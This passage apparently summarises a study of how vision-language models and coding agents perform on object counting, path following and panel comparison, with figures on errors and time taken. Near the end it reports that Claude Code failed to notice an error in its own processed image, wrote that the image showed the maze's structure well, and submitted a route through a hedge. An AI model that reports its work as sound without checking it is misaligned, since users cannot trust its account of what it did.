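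When counting objects, the models left out a larger share as the number in the image grew. On three path-following tasks, they usually went wrong within the first two steps and never completed a path. When comparing two panels, they tended to answer that nothing differed, and missed between 73% and 100% of the real differences. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models lack active observation, the ability to return to an image to test a hypothesis.

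The middle column cannot fully establish this, because the models in those runs could not request another view. They could only reweight what they had received at the start, which is not active perception under the stricter definition that Li and colleagues use. The coding agents are a closer test because they could crop, measure and redraw the images. They opened 18 to 26 images per question on average. They took 12 to 15 minutes on each question, compared with about half a minute for a person, and the best agent solved half of the questions.

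Code worked well for comparing shapes and poorly for following paths, and it often failed on realistic textures such as shadows and cobblestones. The agents then failed to notice the errors in the images their code produced. In one maze, a program labeled a shadowed hedge as a corridor. Claude Code, the agent running it, wrote that the cleaned-up image showed the maze's structure well and submitted a route that passed through the hedge.
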